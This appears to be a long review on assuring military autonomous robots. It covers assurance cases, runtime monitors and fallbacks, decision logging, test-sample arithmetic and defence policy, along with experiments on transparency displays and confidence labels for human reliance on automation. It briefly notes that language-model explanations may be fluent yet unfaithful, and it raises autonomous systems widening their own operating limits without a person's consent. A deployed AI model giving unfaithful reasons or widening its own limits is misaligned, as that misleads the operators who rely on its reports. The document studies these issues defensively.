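| Orders: it stays in its assigned lane | Boundary monitor, navigation tests | Its position is accurate to 2 m | The enemy broadcasts false satellite signals |
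| Use: the squad leader relies on its reports appropriately | Trials with soldiers | The trials resemble combat closely enough | She reads "passable" as "no enemy" |

The top claim follows only if all five sub-claims are true and together cover everything that matters. They may not cover everything. For example, none of them covers noise from the robot's motors, which could give away the squad's position.

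Engineers can answer a defeater with new evidence, a design change or a narrower claim. For the soldier lying below the laser beam, they could measure what the laser detects at ground level, or add a thermal camera to detect body heat. They could also restrict the robot to lanes with no friendly troops ahead, but that would not protect a wounded civilian. If none of these answers is good enough, the Motion claim fails, and so does the top claim.

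The Department of Defense acknowledges that it is hard to say how confident anyone should be in the finished argument. If engineers are 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims, and the doubts are independent, they should be only about 77% confident that all five are true. In practice, many of the individual figures would themselves be judgements. Large cases are also slow to write and difficult to check, and a developer who writes both the claims and the objections has a motive to choose weak objections. Kapusta and colleagues require a review before anyone accepts the case, but leave the choice of reviewers and the acceptable level of risk to each organisation.

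### One event, from alarm to revised limits

Suppose the robot is driving along the lane at 5 m/s and approaches fog at the 250 m mark. An out-of-distribution detector flags the images as unlike the training data. The monitor therefore assumes that distance readings may be up to 3 m too high and that the sensors can detect a person only within 6 m.

By the stopping rule in the earlier worked example, the robot needs 8 m to stop from 5 m/s, or 11 m with the allowance for error, and it can't see that far in the fog. At 2 m/s it needs 2.6 m, or 5.6 m with the allowance, so it can continue safely at that speed. The fallback controller therefore slows it to 2 m/s instead of stopping it. Slowing takes about 6 m, including the brake delay, so the monitor has to act before the robot enters the fog.

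The squad leader then gets a message: "Fog at 250 m. Speed cut to 2 m/s. Mine detector working. People visible only within 6 m. Report up to 45 seconds late." The 45 seconds is the extra time the robot would need if the fog covered the remaining 150 m. She learns from the message what happened and what to expect, and she can work out that nobody has checked the treeline beyond the fog.

The robot also stores its sensor readings, the alarm, the speed change and the message. Engineers later compare this log with what was in the lane. Suppose they collect 40 such fog events and find two in which the distance reading was 4 m too high. The 3 m assumption in the Motion row is then false. With a 4 m allowance, the robot would need 6.6 m at 2 m/s, which is more than it can see. The engineers therefore cut its speed limit in fog to 1.4 m/s and revise the case.

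Kapusta and colleagues make a fielded system's assurance depend on upkeep, which includes monitoring operations, collecting feedback from operators, controlling software versions and reassessing the system after major changes or incidents.

However, if the robot misses a mine and no monitor raises an alarm, the log looks like the record of an uneventful mission. Engineers who study only the alarms will therefore learn very little about missed mines, though they will learn a lot about conditions that trigger alarms, such as fog. To test the Detection claim in service, someone has to use a different detector to sweep a sample of the lanes that the robot reported clear.

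### TRACE: one record for investigators and users

The message and the log in this example describe the same decision, so it makes sense to produce both from one record. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes a design for this called TRACE, short for Transparent Reasoning Architecture for Credible Execution. It has four layers:

1. A perception layer lists each object and the sensor readings that support it.
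2. A belief layer records what the robot infers from those objects, such as "aisle blocked", and links each inference to its evidence.
3. An action layer records the chosen action, the alternatives, the reason for the choice and the conditions that would have changed it.
4. A verification layer compares what the robot did with what it intended, and adds a time-stamped entry to the log.

In Temel's example, a warehouse robot detects a worker 1.5 m away, estimates the collision risk at 0.70 and stops. The record also includes two conditions: the robot would have slowed if the worker had been at least 2 m away, and continued if the risk had been below 0.2. These conditions could help a soldier as well as an investigator. For the robot in the fog, the equivalent would be "normal speed resumes when visibility passes 11 m".

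Temel tested TRACE on 500 simulated decisions, 100 in each of five warehouse scenes. The simulation made ten decisions a second, so the test covered 50 seconds of driving. Temel reports that 98.6% of the factors behind the decisions could be traced to sensor evidence, that the log covered 99.0% of the period, and that 98.1% of decisions could be reconstructed. Keeping the records took about 0.12 milliseconds per decision.

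These figures are weak evidence. The last one conflicts with Temel's own count of 23 decisions out of 500 without a full record, which would make it 95.4%. The simulation also had built-in fault rates, including a 2% chance of a truncated reason and a 2.5% chance that the alternatives would time out. Together they would leave about 23 records in 500 incomplete, so the result mostly reflects the rates built into the simulation. Temel estimated the scores of rival explanation methods from their general design and didn't run them. No investigator tried to use the records, as Temel acknowledges.

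TRACE can record that a network classified an object as a pedestrian and which laser points it used, but not whether the network was right, and better testing wouldn't change this. If the scouting robot overlooks a mine, a perfect TRACE record would show no mine detected, a low risk and a decision to continue. An investigator could use the record to establish that the fault lay in detection, not route planning, but the squad would have had no warning.

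### Failures between the robot and the soldier

A correct message can still fail if it arrives too late or takes too long to read. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, offer a way to look for such failures while a system is still on paper. Analysts take five steps:

1. They draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side, as two loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.
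2. They mark each point where information passes between the loops.
3. They go through a general list of ways in which that exchange could fail.
4. They adapt the list to the particular system.
5. They trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

In step 3, analysts ask how often the machine's output is acceptable, whether its errors follow a pattern, and whether the same input always produces the same output. They also ask whether a small change in the input changes the output a lot, how the machine reports uncertainty, and whether its performance declines gradually at the edge of its design conditions. Other questions concern the user, who may use the output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it.

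Larwood and colleagues consider a hypothetical air traffic control system that recommends a new landing order when an aircraft needs to land unexpectedly. Data from unusual conditions, or small changes in the input, could make the recommendation change repeatedly or become too complicated to understand in time. A busy controller might then start ignoring the system (disuse) or accept its recommendations without understanding them (misuse).

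On the scouting robot, this analysis would probably show that if visibility wavers around 11 m at the edge of the fog, the robot could switch between 2 and 5 m/s every few seconds and send a message each time. Designers can fix this by having the robot slow down when visibility drops below 11 m but speed up again only when it rises above, say, 14 m.

The method lists possible failures but does not estimate how often they happen. It also depends on the analysts' imagination, and Larwood and colleagues have not shown that teams who use it find more problems than teams who don't. They present it as an addition to established human-factors work. It helps an assurance case by supplying defeaters for the Use row early enough to change the design.

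### Why safe motion is not mission success

Suppose the leader wants the robot to inspect a culvert halfway along the lane, where an enemy could hide explosives. The robot's planner leaves out the culvert, and the robot drives carefully to the end of the lane and reports "clear". None of the monitors that check its motion raises an alarm, because the robot never comes close to hitting anything.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* adds a monitor for this kind of error. The mission specification lists the checkpoints the vehicle must visit, its goal, the areas it must avoid and its remaining fuel budget. Before the vehicle carries out a command, the monitor predicts the next few steps. It accepts the command only if, at each step, the vehicle would remain safe and could still complete the mission. Otherwise, a fallback controller slows the vehicle and keeps it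 in its lane.

Tsai and Hariri, who developed it, compared six configurations in a driving simulation. They inserted faults into the commands, so that the planner skipped checkpoints, entered forbidden areas or wasted its budget, and ran each configuration 108 times.

| Configuration | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Entered a forbidden area | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
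| No runtime assurance | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Checks the current mission state | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Predicts vehicle safety only | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 |
| ORCA, a collision-avoidance method | 40% | 0% | 41% | 49.6 |
| Simplex, for vehicle safety | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Predicts vehicle safety and mission progress | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The three vehicle-safety methods detected no mission faults because they had no information about checkpoints or budgets. The monitor that checks the current mission state knew the mission rules and detected 41% of the faults, yet it completed no more missions than the faulty planner did alone. By the time a rule was visibly broken, it was often too late to recover. Completing more missions required predicting far enough ahead. The new monitor completed 52% of missions when it predicted one step and 72% when it predicted four.

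It still failed on more than a quarter of missions. Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 of the failed runs, and in all of them the fallback activated but couldn't rescue the mission. Twenty-four also involved a failure of vehicle safety, and most were in dense traffic. Detection was late or absent in only nine. A better monitor would therefore help less than a better fallback, such as one that could plan a new route to the missed checkpoint.

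The runs used only three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts, so they are less varied than 108 independent missions would be. The researchers also chose faults that their monitor was built to detect. The experiment is enough to show that a vehicle can drive safely and still fail its mission, but the 73% figure shouldn't go into an assurance case for a ground robot, because that robot would face mud, broken radios and an enemy.

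If the fog in the example covered the last 350 m of the lane, the robot would need 175 seconds to cross it at 2 m/s, instead of 70 seconds at full speed. If the squad had to cross within two minutes, a mission-level monitor could warn the leader when the robot reached the fog that its report would come too late, while she still had time to send scouts.

### Degraded operation or a halt

The fallback in the fog example keeps the robot working at reduced speed. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) calls this graceful degradation and treats it as a central benefit of runtime monitoring. For example, a robot that has lost its thermal camera could still look for mines and mark the treeline "not checked", and one that has lost its mine detector could still send video.

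Suppose a fault raises the breaching robot's chance of missing a mine from 1% to 5% while soldiers wait behind it under fire. Its monitor can't compare that added risk with the danger of halting. The commander can judge that danger better, so it seems sensible for her to choose before the mission whether a given fault should make the robot halt, slow down or reverse out of the lane.

Sofia and colleagues also want systems to adjust during operation how much risk they accept. This is harder to defend in an assurance case, because the people who approved the case accepted a particular level of risk. The related question of when an autonomous system may extend its own operating conditions without asking a person is a research topic in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025).

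Each degraded mode also needs its own evidence. A robot with four modes has 12 possible switches between them, and a fault in any of them could leave the robot in the wrong mode. Under US weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's operational test director can require extra testing of each new or revised operating state of an autonomous weapon. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

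### How many missions are enough?

The Detection claim says that the robot misses the mines on fewer than 1 in 1,000 mined lanes. Suppose engineers test it on n mined lanes and it never fails. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^n. To claim a rate below p with 95% confidence, they need enough lanes to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

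For p = 0.001 this gives 2,995, or about 3,000 missions. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives roughly the same number. The 95% means that a robot that failed once in every 1,000 lanes, or more often, would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test.

Only lanes with mines count towards the total, since a robot with a broken detector would also correctly report every empty lane as clear. At 20 missions a day, the 3,000-mission test takes 150 days. If the robot fails once, the engineers need about 4,700 missions in total to support the same claim, and after two failures they need about 6,300. A robot that misses mines on only 1 lane in 10,000 is ten times better than the claim requires, but it still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 missions.

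A smaller test supports a much weaker claim:

| Missions without a failure | Failure rate that engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% or higher |
| 200 | 1.5% or higher |
| 300 | 1% or higher |
| 3,000 | 0.1% or higher |

The calculation assumes that the missions are independent, they resemble future missions, and the robot stays the same. Three thousand runs over the same ten lanes provide limited evidence about how the robot will perform elsewhere. If 2,900 of the runs were on dry fields and 100 in woodland, engineers can rule out only a woodland failure rate of about 3% or more.

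A software update causes a similar problem, because the earlier missions tested the robot with its old software. Sofia and colleagues describe a "lifecycle paradox" in defence, where forces buy hardware to last for decades but need to change the software within days or even hours. If developers retrain the mine detector every two weeks, the test team can run 280 missions on each version at 20 a day. Even with no failures, those missions would rule out only failure rates of about 1.1% or more.

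If the update is small, the earlier missions still provide some evidence, but engineers have to judge how much because the formula can't be used to calculate it. They can preserve more of the evidence by keeping critical software separate from the rest, which the Department of Defense calls code isolation. If an update changes only the mine detector, and the brakes, monitor and fallback run on separate code, the evidence for the Motion claim still holds and the engineers have to rebuild only the evidence for Detection. An assurance case shows this difference because it links each piece of evidence to a particular claim, whereas a single pass mark for the whole robot would hide it.

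Engineers can use simulation to run many more missions and to search for conditions in which the robot fails. But a simulated mission counts towards the 3,000 only to the extent that the simulator reproduces how the detector responds to a mine in wet clay, which engineers have to check with real mines.

The arithmetic also leaves out the enemy, who will look for conditions that the testers didn't create.

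### What official guidance asks for

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook for test teams, which is not binding, recommends assurance cases, tests that try to defeat the system, and testing that continues after a system enters service. It treats runtime assurance partly as a test tool, since testers can use it to put an unproven controller in difficult situations without losing the vehicle. It also suggests certifying a system one task at a time, as forces do with human trainees. The scouting robot might first qualify for dry farmland in daylight, then for woodland after further tests.

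The European Defence Agency's white paper of May 2025 puts more weight on runtime assurance. It points out that the operating conditions of an airliner change slowly and with plenty of notice, while an enemy deliberately changes those of a military system. It concludes that developers can do less of the assurance work in advance, so monitors have to do more of it during operation. This follows only for dangers that a monitor can measure. For example, a new type of plastic mine would make the Detection claim false without setting off any alarm.

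The white paper is also inconsistent about deception. It describes enemies who hide and mislead to manipulate a military system's performance, but a few pages later it dismisses tricks such as painting tanks pink as a remote concern, because autonomous vehicles still struggle with basic tasks such as travelling cross-country without GPS. This may be a reasonable order of priorities for a research programme, but it is poor advice for anyone about to field a mine-detecting robot, because the enemy chooses which mines the robot has to find.

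In April 2025, the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs with the US Department of Defense, issued a guidebook on autonomous weapons that covers operators' trust as well as reliability. In the UK, Defence Standard 00-56 has long required contractors to submit a safety case (an assurance case about safety). The US Department of Defense's definition of an assurance case closely resembles the British one. The UK Ministry of Defence's main AI policy, JSP 936 (2024), sets mandatory rules and requires defence organisations to name a senior officer responsible for their use of AI.

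The strongest US requirements are in Directive 3000.09, but they apply only to weapons. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Developers must test them under realistic conditions, check that critical safety features still work after later changes, and watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing. These rules don't cover an unarmed scouting robot, though the Department of Defense recommends following their principles for all autonomous systems.

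The version of the directive described here dates from January 2023, and its future is uncertain. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Trump ordered a rewrite in a memorandum of 5 June 2026, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. In late July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, was still arguing for an update to the directive's definitions rather than a complete revision. Developers should check which version is in force before building a case around the 2023 requirements.

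The directive's retesting rules also depend on the operational test director's office, which decides when a changed system needs new tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office to cut its staff by about half. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth has since created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership. The new manager may speed up buying and fielding but doesn't replace an independent tester.

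### The claim that engineering tests can't support

Engineers can work on the first four rows of the scouting robot's case without a squad leader, but the claim in the Use row is that she will follow a good report, check a doubtful one, and notice when the fog message gives her a reason to check. Test-range missions provide no evidence about any of this, even if the robot completes 3,000 of them.

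Kapusta and colleagues suggest that explanations can control some risks by giving users a chance to avoid a mishap. If the case relies on the fog message for this, then the message is a safety measure like the brakes, and someone has to test whether it works by measuring what soldiers do after they read it. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends measuring whether people understand the situation, know who is in control and share information in time, including when they are tired or overloaded, but it describes its models and measures for human-machine teams as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

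Adding soldiers to the 3,000 missions wouldn't be enough either. A leader who judges each report carefully and one who follows the robot blindly will behave in much the same way unless a report is wrong. A robot that meets the Detection claim gives a false "clear" on fewer than 1 in 1,000 mined lanes, so researchers need to make it fail on purpose to find out which kind of leader they have.

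## Experiments on whether explanations help people rely on machines correctly

Researchers who include some wrong advice in an experiment can measure how often a squad leader accepts correct advice and how often she rejects wrong advice. If an explanation makes her accept more advice whether it is right or wrong, it has only made the robot more persuasive.

### What an explanation can contain

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out the SAT model, which military researchers often use to design displays. The model is based on a theory of how pilots keep track of a fight. A pilot notices enemy aircraft, works out what they are doing, and predicts what they will do next. The SAT model applies the same three steps to a machine teammate. The table shows what the scouting robot might tell the squad leader at each level, along with other common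 forms of explanation.

| Form | What the leader learns | Example from the lane |
|---|---|---|
| SAT Level 1 | The robot's state, aim and current action | "Searching the left side of the lane" |
| SAT Level 2 | Its reasoning | "Right side too soft for the tracks" |
| SAT Level 3 | The expected result and its uncertainty | "Finished in 80 seconds, may lose radio contact at the culvert" |
| Feature attribution | Which parts of the input most influenced the output | A camera image with a patch of soil highlighted |
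| Contrastive answer | Why the robot chose one option over another | "Would have taken the right side if the ground were dry" |
| Confidence display | How likely the output is to be correct | "Clear, 97%" |
| After-action account | How the robot reached its decisions, told later | A replay of its sensor readings and choices |

A Level 3 display usually includes the first two levels as well. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, an Australian defence review, notes that Chen and colleagues thought users might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome when time is short. Nobody had tested that suggestion when she wrote.

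"Uncertainty" can also mean several things. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US expert committee, distinguishes uncertainty about the data, about what the data mean, about what will happen next, and about whether a decision will work. The scouting robot might be unsure because fog hides the lane, because a buried object could be a mine or a drainpipe, or because an enemy patrol might arrive. A single figure of 70% doesn't show which of these is the cause, and the leader needs to know because she can wait for fog to lift but has to send someone to examine a buried object.

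### Whether the explanation is true

An explanation has high fidelity if it describes what actually produced the action. Some early AI programs could give such explanations almost automatically. MYCIN, a medical program, worked through written rules and could explain a conclusion by listing the rules it had used. The National Academies point out that these lists often contained more than people wanted to know, or reasoning they couldn't follow. A neural network has no such list of rules, so engineers use separate methods to estimate what influenced its output.

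These estimates can mislead. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood gives an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. An image classifier was given a picture of a dog. One heatmap showed which parts of the picture counted as evidence for a Siberian husky, another showed the evidence for a transverse flute, and the two looked almost the same. A heatmap can show where the relevant pixels are without showing how the network interpreted them. On the lane, a highlighted patch of soil might look the same to the squad leader whether the network had classified it as a mine or a molehill.

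Engineers can test an explanation's fidelity by changing the factor it names. If the robot reports that it went left because the right side was too soft, they can rerun the decision in simulation with firm ground on the right. If the robot still goes left, soft ground wasn't the deciding factor.

Explanations written by language models need the same test. A language model can give a fluent reason for a decision, but fluency doesn't show that the reason played any part in it. When a model explains another system's decision, the explanation also depends on which records the model receives. A well-written mission summary could therefore be wrong about why a robot turned left.

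Users may not notice when an explanation is flawed. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a paper on AI advice for evaluating tutors' feedback, summarises earlier research on this problem. When the AI's answer was correct but its explanation was flawed, most people didn't immediately doubt the answer but tried to make sense of the explanation. They were more likely to question the AI when a visual explanation conflicted with a written one. Showing both could help an analyst who has time to compare them, but probably not a squad leader under fire.

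Wood credits DARPA's explainable AI programme with much of the field's growing visibility. He says the field has two aims: to make models easier to explain without losing accuracy, and to help people understand, appropriately trust and manage them. Engineers can work on the first aim, and check how faithfully explanations reflect the model, without involving users, but the second requires evidence of what users do with the explanations.

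### An experiment with uncrewed vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known military experiment on this question. Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles through a computer. For each mission, a software agent recommended a Plan A and offered a Plan B as a second choice. Every participant completed eight missions on each of three displays. In three of each eight missions, Plan A was wrong because of outside information such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

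The basic display showed only the plans. The next added the agent's reasoning about factors such as speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities, in text and in a wheel-shaped graphic. The fullest display added information about uncertainty, such as a note that the effect of fog on speed was unknown.

Bhaskara reports the acceptance and rejection rates for the two fuller displays. The rates for the basic display are worked out from the increases she reports. The last two columns combine all these rates with the agent's record of five correct recommendations in every eight.

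| Display | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Chose the right plan overall | Accepted the agent's advice overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% | 64% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 63% |

Participants accepted about the same share of recommendations with all three displays, but they became much better at choosing which to accept. The uncertainty information raised their rejection of wrong advice by 14 percentage points and barely changed how they treated correct advice. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time as the displays showed more information.

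Always following the agent would have given the right answer 62.5% of the time, so participants with the fullest display did much better than the agent alone. By contrast, human-AI teams often beat people working alone but fail to beat the AI alone, according to *AI Knows Best?*.

Participants had two advantages that a squad leader might lack. They could see intelligence that the agent had overlooked, so they could compare its reasons with what they knew. The supporting information on the display was also always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. The scouting robot's reasons, like a TRACE record, wouldn't reveal a mine that its detector had missed.

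Participants also rated their trust in the agent's decisions higher with the fullest display than with the basic one, although the agent was equally reliable throughout. Their choices show that they had become more selective about following the agent, whereas the ratings alone would have suggested growing over-trust. They may have rated the agent more highly because they could now see when to ignore it.

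### A robot that travels with a squad

A similar Army study shows that the effect of explanations depends heavily on the task. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) asked 45 students to monitor a simulated ground robot moving with soldiers. Each student used one of three displays. The first showed the state of the robot's battery, mechanics, sensors and communications. The second added safer areas and zones of enemy shelling, radio jamming and difficult terrain. The third added the robot's expected condition at the end of the route and used fainter symbols for uncertain hazards.

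Students with the fuller displays were far better at answering questions about why the robot's resources had fallen, but the basic display didn't contain that information. On four questions that everyone could answer from their display, average scores for the three displays were 78%, 78% and 76%. Workload didn't differ significantly either.

The two trust questionnaires gave inconsistent results. On one, trust rose slightly during the experiment among students with the second display and fell slightly among those with the first or third. The other, also given before and after the task, showed no such difference. Because the students only monitored the robot and never accepted or rejected its advice, even a clear rise in trust would not have shown whether they relied on it more sensibly.

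### When more information hurts

Bhaskara's review covers an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which participants guided a convoy through a simulated city. A software agent sometimes recommended a new route. The basic display showed only the recommendation. A second display added the reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third also showed how long ago that information had arrived.

Participants who saw the reason for a recommendation accepted wrong recommendations less often than those who saw only the recommendation. Adding the age of the report removed most of this benefit. A soldier would normally want to know whether a fog report is an hour old, but participants apparently found the age ambiguous because they couldn't tell from it whether the fog was still there.

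The group that saw only the recommendation and its reason accepted the fewest wrong recommendations, but gave the agent the lowest trust scores and the display the lowest usability ratings. A developer who chose a display by user preference would have rejected the most helpful one.

These benefits don't always appear. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that showing the agent's reasoning reduced complacency in one experiment but made little difference in another. In an earlier route-planning experiment that Bhaskara describes, participants who saw predicted resource use used more fuel than those who saw only the agent's reasoning.

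### Better judgement or more agreement?

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate good judgement from a general tendency to agree. Let H be the share of correct advice that a person accepts and F the share of wrong advice that she accepts. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
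- bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that a person is better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. A more negative c means that she leans more towards accepting advice.

These formulas, applied to the average rates in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, give a d′ of about 0.8 with the basic display, 1.6 with reasoning added, and 2.1 with both reasoning and uncertainty. The corresponding values of c are −0.29, −0.34 and −0.17. The fullest display therefore improved judgement and slightly reduced the tendency to agree.

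Later experiments have found a different pattern. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions. On every mission they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles by weighing travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. An automated recommender suggested a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. One display showed only how much weight the recommender gave each factor, while a fuller one showed its calculations and which conditions, such as rain, it had included.

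With the fuller display, students accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster, and reported lower workload and higher trust. But they didn't reject more of the wrong advice, even though the display contained evidence of the mistake. For example, if the recommender had left out rain, the chart had no rain symbol. Students may have read the display as support for the recommendation without checking it against the map.

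Sensitivity and the bias towards agreement both rose. That bias isn't necessarily harmful here, because the extra agreement was with correct advice. But the paper also describes a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people with a fuller display rejected wrong advice less often and were worse at telling good advice from bad.

Overall accuracy can hide this danger. Suppose a machine is right 75% of the time, and an explanation raises users' acceptance of its correct advice from 80% to 90%, and of its wrong advice from 40% to 50%. Users then make the right choice 80% of the time instead of 75%. In every hundred decisions, they wrongly reject 7.5 correct recommendations instead of 15, but follow 12.5 wrong ones instead of 10. If following wrong advice is ten times as harmful as rejecting correct advice, the total harm to the squad rises by about 15%, even though a developer could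 truthfully report that the explanation improved accuracy.

In two studies of a similar vehicle task, letting participants decide when to see an explanation made them no more accurate than a fixed display did (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025, *Adaptable Automation Transparency*). Participants opened the fuller display on 41% of missions, and more often on missions that they found difficult. The risk attached to the decision did not affect how often they opened it.

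In these two studies, even a fixed fuller display didn't improve accuracy, although it made decisions faster. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined the results with their earlier experiments on the same kind of task, the fuller display was still better for accuracy, speed, workload and trust. Other reviews mostly agree. The National Academies cite a 2022 review of 15 studies that found significant benefits from transparency, and the 2024 paper cites reviews and meta-analyses that link transparency to more accurate use of automation without added time or workload.

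A display that shows a machine's reasoning probably helps on average. There is much weaker evidence that it helps people catch the machine's mistakes, which is often the more important benefit for soldiers. Much of the evidence also comes from students with a single task, although the 2024 paper cites studies of experts in more realistic settings, including one on soldiers' manoeuvres, that generally support transparency.

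The National Academies also warn that explanations can increase trust even when they contain no meaningful new information. Lee and See's theory of trust suggests why. People may trust a machine because they follow its reasoning, but also because it resembles something they already trust or makes them feel safe. A robot that reports in crisp military language could gain trust through this resemblance without its reports being any more accurate.

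Another approach is to warn people when their trust seems wrong. Taylor reports that Okamura and Yamada tested four types of warning, and all of them improved calibration compared with no warning. But a warning to check is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what to look for. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, feedback that told participants to slow down and check the display carefully had no effect on accuracy, whereas showing more of the machine's reasoning helped.

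### Confidence displays

A confidence display is meant to show how far to trust each recommendation, instead of giving one reliability figure for the whole system. McGuirl and Sarter tested this in 2006 with pilots who had to respond to ice forming on an aircraft. Some pilots saw only the decision aid's overall reliability, while others saw a graph of its current and past confidence. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the pilots with the graph were less likely to follow wrong advice, but many adopted a simple rule of rejecting all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct.

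Their rule made sense in that experiment. The aid was right 89% of the time when it showed high confidence, but only 25% of the time when it showed low confidence. Because there were only two options, someone who always rejected the low-confidence advice would be right 75% of the time in those cases.

The 2024 experiment tested confidence labels as well as displays of reasoning. About half the students saw a label on each recommendation and learned that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. When the label showed lower confidence, they rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the correct advice, and they took longer. Overall, they did no better than students without labels.

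The difference between 25% and 60% may explain much of this. Advice that is right 60% of the time is still better than automatically choosing the alternative, so the label could help only if it led students to look harder at the recommender's reasoning. The fuller display improved their judgement overall, but it gave no extra benefit when the label showed lower confidence. Other experiments have given mixed results. Bartlett and McCarley found that showing confidence as a rating, as odds or as a percentage did not help people judge whether an image had more blue or orange dots. But Wiczorek and Manzey found that graded alarms helped people who also had another task to do, perhaps because they had less time to check for themselves.

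A percentage also needs a decision rule. In the earlier minefield example, the leader should check whenever the chance of mines is above one in 50. A report of "clear, 95%" leaves a one in 20 chance of mines, so she should check. Labelling that report "high confidence" would encourage her to cross without checking. "Check before crossing" would be a better message, if the commander had agreed on the threshold beforehand.

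All of this assumes that the confidence figure is right. Researchers can ensure that it is in a laboratory, but a neural network's confidence can be badly wrong, as the TRIM road tests showed. To test a robot that reports "clear, 95%", engineers would have to collect many such reports and check whether about 95% of those lanes were clear. They would need to repeat the test in fog and after the enemy changed its mines.

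### A display for a dogfight

Taylor's prototype applies these ideas to a fighter pilot who supervises an AI during a dogfight. He showed it in 2022 as a virtual-reality version of a helmet display. It has three main cues:

- a situation indicator, which shows whether the AI judges the aircraft to be attacking, neutral or defending, and which way the fight is moving;
- a win estimate, such as "W30: 75", meaning a 75% chance of winning in the next 30 seconds;
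- a manoeuvre warning, which shows the direction and force of an upcoming turn and adds a spoken alert if the turn will be especially hard.

The cues fit Chen and colleagues' suggestion for urgent decisions because they show the current situation and what comes next but leave out most of the reasoning. The manoeuvre warning is useful because a pilot looking at another screen needs to brace before a violent turn.

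Pilots found the situation indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. Taylor's team found the win estimate difficult to calculate. It was meant to come from a separate assessor that compared the fight with the AI's past performance in similar situations, but Taylor concluded that the estimate would probably have to include the AI's own assessment too. The manoeuvre warning wasn't fully working when pilots tried the display. The team expected the warning to be more useful in a real aircraft, where the pilot would feel the turn.

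These are early reactions, with no measurements of whether pilots took control at better moments. The win estimate also doesn't include the pilot's own chance of winning, and a 40% chance with the AI in control is a reason to take over only if the pilot would do better. A low figure could mean that the aircraft is losing, or just that the fight will last longer than 30 seconds.

Taylor concludes that a display that calibrates trust must sometimes prompt the pilot to trust the AI less. He adds that a bad display can damage trust even when the AI is flying well. The display also depends on data from the AI's developers, and that data differs from one AI to another. If a squadron replaced its dogfighting software, a "75" on the display might mean something slightly different.

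### Wood's case for handlers instead of explanations

Wood doubts that explanations are the right way to prepare soldiers to use opaque AI. He argues that explainable AI mainly helps the people who design systems and investigate their failures.

Wood begins with weapons that need no explanation, such as missiles that home in on radar signals and the many ship defences that select targets by speed and direction. Users need to know when these weapons work and when they don't, but they can learn this without knowing how to repair or program them. Even an opaque system may be acceptable if its task leaves little room for serious mistakes. Wood's example is an AI that flies dogfights, where he thinks there is much less risk of attacking the wrong target.

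He then considers opaque systems that face harder choices. If a weapon operates without human supervision, nobody can read its explanations during the mission. Its developers also can't explain every decision in advance, because they don't know what the weapon will encounter or from what angle. Any list of the factors that might matter would be either incomplete or too long to use.

If a person can intervene, an explanation could in principle help, but Wood thinks it faces a similar problem. An explanation short enough to read in combat will probably omit the subtle factors behind an error, while one that includes them will be too long or too technical. A soldier who has seen many good decisions, each with an explanation, may also start to treat the explanation as a justification and miss a flawed decision.

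Wood also worries that armed forces may assume that anyone with general AI training can operate any explainable system, or that a thoughtful person who reads the explanations doesn't need long experience with the particular machine. Explainability could then become a "check box" that replaces the training that would have prevented mistakes.

His alternative is to treat soldiers as handlers of AI systems, like the handlers of combat dogs. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasoning, but its training makes it usually predictable, and its handler learns to recognise the situations in which it may not be. An animal psychologist may know more about why dogs behave as they do, but the handler can probably predict this particular dog better.

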